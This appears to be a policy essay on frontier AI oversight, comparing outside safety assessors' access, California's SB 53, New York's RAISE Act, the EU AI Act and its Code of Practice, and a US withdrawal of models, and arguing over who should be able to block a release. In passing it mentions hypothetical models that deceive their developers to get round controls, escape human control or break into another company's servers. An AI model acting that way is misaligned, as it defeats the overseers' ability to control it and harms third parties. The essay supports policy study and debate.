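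Critics compared the pilot with Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not "employee-like", and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

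*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, since publishing it would help attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that the evidence for a launch is weak, which is most useful before the launch.

Better access would not solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Cotra proposes making more of the evidence public so that standards can develop through open argument. If that is right, a good evaluator's private verdict is a poor substitute for public evidence, and the heavy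 redactions in METR's November assessment also make it harder to develop those standards.

### What the law requires

Three laws apply or will soon apply to developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how developers can meet the EU duties.

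| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to reduce risk |
| Report | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
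| Assess | As the developer's own framework describes | As the developer's own framework describes | Yes, with testing | Yes, usually with outside evaluators |
| Refrain from release | No | No | If the Commission requires it | If the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| If evidence is missing | The developer's own rules apply | The developer's own rules apply | The Commission can demand it or test the model | The developer must allow for the uncertainty |

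SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the statute doesn't specify what a framework must forbid. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that promised in its framework to hold a model back when tests are missing would break the law by releasing it, while one that made no such promise could release the same model legally.

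The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model could break into another company's servers without meeting either description.

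The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended version sets a faster reporting deadline than California's, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

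The EU goes furthest. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks and protect it against theft. The developer doesn't need permission to launch, but the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on the model if the documents are insufficient, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

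Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Their criteria must include a safety margin for weak tests and other uncertainties. If a signatory looks for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. This is the clearest treatment of missing evidence in these texts, but the developer still sets and applies the criteria. Signatories should send the EU's AI Office a full report on the model by launch, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Meta has declined to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it.

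### The models that Washington withdrew

US federal law has no equivalent, but the US government has used the strongest power of any government. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

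*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although no statute requires developers to ask permission and the order describes access as voluntary. But the word "voluntary" is a poor guide to how companies will behave, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government.

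The arrangement is worse than licensing in its lack of transparency. A licensing law would normally state what an applicant has to show, who decides and how to appeal. In November, The Information reported that the government would not disclose how the framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Developers therefore can't prepare evidence to meet its standard, and the public can't tell whether officials released a model because it passed a test or because they changed their minds.

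The episode shows that a government can quickly close a gate after launch, at least for a model that runs on the developer's own computers.

### A regulator that can block, or an evaluator that cannot

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether the law should let an outside body block a release. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A draft bill it shared with Congress would let the federal government block a model. OpenAI has proposed an evaluator that could not block a release.

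Anthropic's version may be weaker than it sounds. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that the bill sets an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model and would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to Calvin by defending Anthropic's record and listing costly steps it had taken for safety, including its support for SB 53. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei also accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

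A regulator's formal power to block a release matters less than who has to prove what. If the regulator has to prove that Heron is dangerous, missing evidence favours release, just as it favoured launching Challenger. If the developer has to prove that Heron is safe enough, the gate stays closed when evidence is missing.

In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Under the law at the time, it could begin after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, didn't know that the drug caused birth defects, but she told Merrell that its safety evidence was inadequate. Each time Merrell sent more evidence and she found that inadequate too, the 60 days started again. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects in thousands of babies. Later that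 year Congress ended automatic approval.

Kelsey could hold the gate closed because she could reject an application as incomplete without proving any harm. An evaluator without that power could only have published her doubts while Merrell sold the drug. But Kelsey had an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, since pharmacologists broadly agreed on what a proper safety study looked like. Cotra complains that nobody can yet say what one would look like for loss of control. A regulator allowed to demand evidence that no one knows how to produce could hold back every model indefinitely.

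The shortage of experts favours OpenAI's approach in the short run. Few people can judge these systems, and many of them work for the developers. An evaluator without legal powers can start work with the staff it has, while an agency would have to hire from the same small group and set up formal procedures. Speed is a weaker argument for OpenAI's approach. Roughly ten weeks passed between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so a 30-day review of each would have taken up more than two-fifths of that time. Reviews would be a heavy burden if they all took the full 30 days, but a light one if most models got through in a week.

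Both designs are open to capture. Companies have more reason to lobby a regulator that can block them and to offer its staff jobs. An evaluator without powers depends on access that the company can withdraw, and it may soften its findings to keep that access. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of this pressure without giving the evaluator a veto.

The best argument against giving a government the power to block models is that it could misuse that power for political ends. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for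 Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. If an administration could also block models on safety grounds, it would have another way to punish a company it disliked, and it could use the uncertainty in safety evidence as a pretext.

But leaving the power out of the law doesn't remove the danger. The Commerce Department already closed the gate in June, using a power meant for something else and without published criteria. A statute could restrain officials as well as developers if it specified when the government may block a model, required written reasons and gave the company a quick court hearing.

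A middle course would let a technical body delay a launch for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, if it lists the missing evidence. A longer hold would need a separate decision, with reasons that a court can review. This would limit the damage officials could do to a company they disliked, and evaluators could get time for a test without proving that the model would cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the gate opens or stays closed if the delay ends and the evidence is still missing, even though the developer has done everything it could. For a model that could cause irreversible harm, opening the gate automatically would repeat the mistake Congress corrected in 1962, when it ended automatic approval of new drugs.
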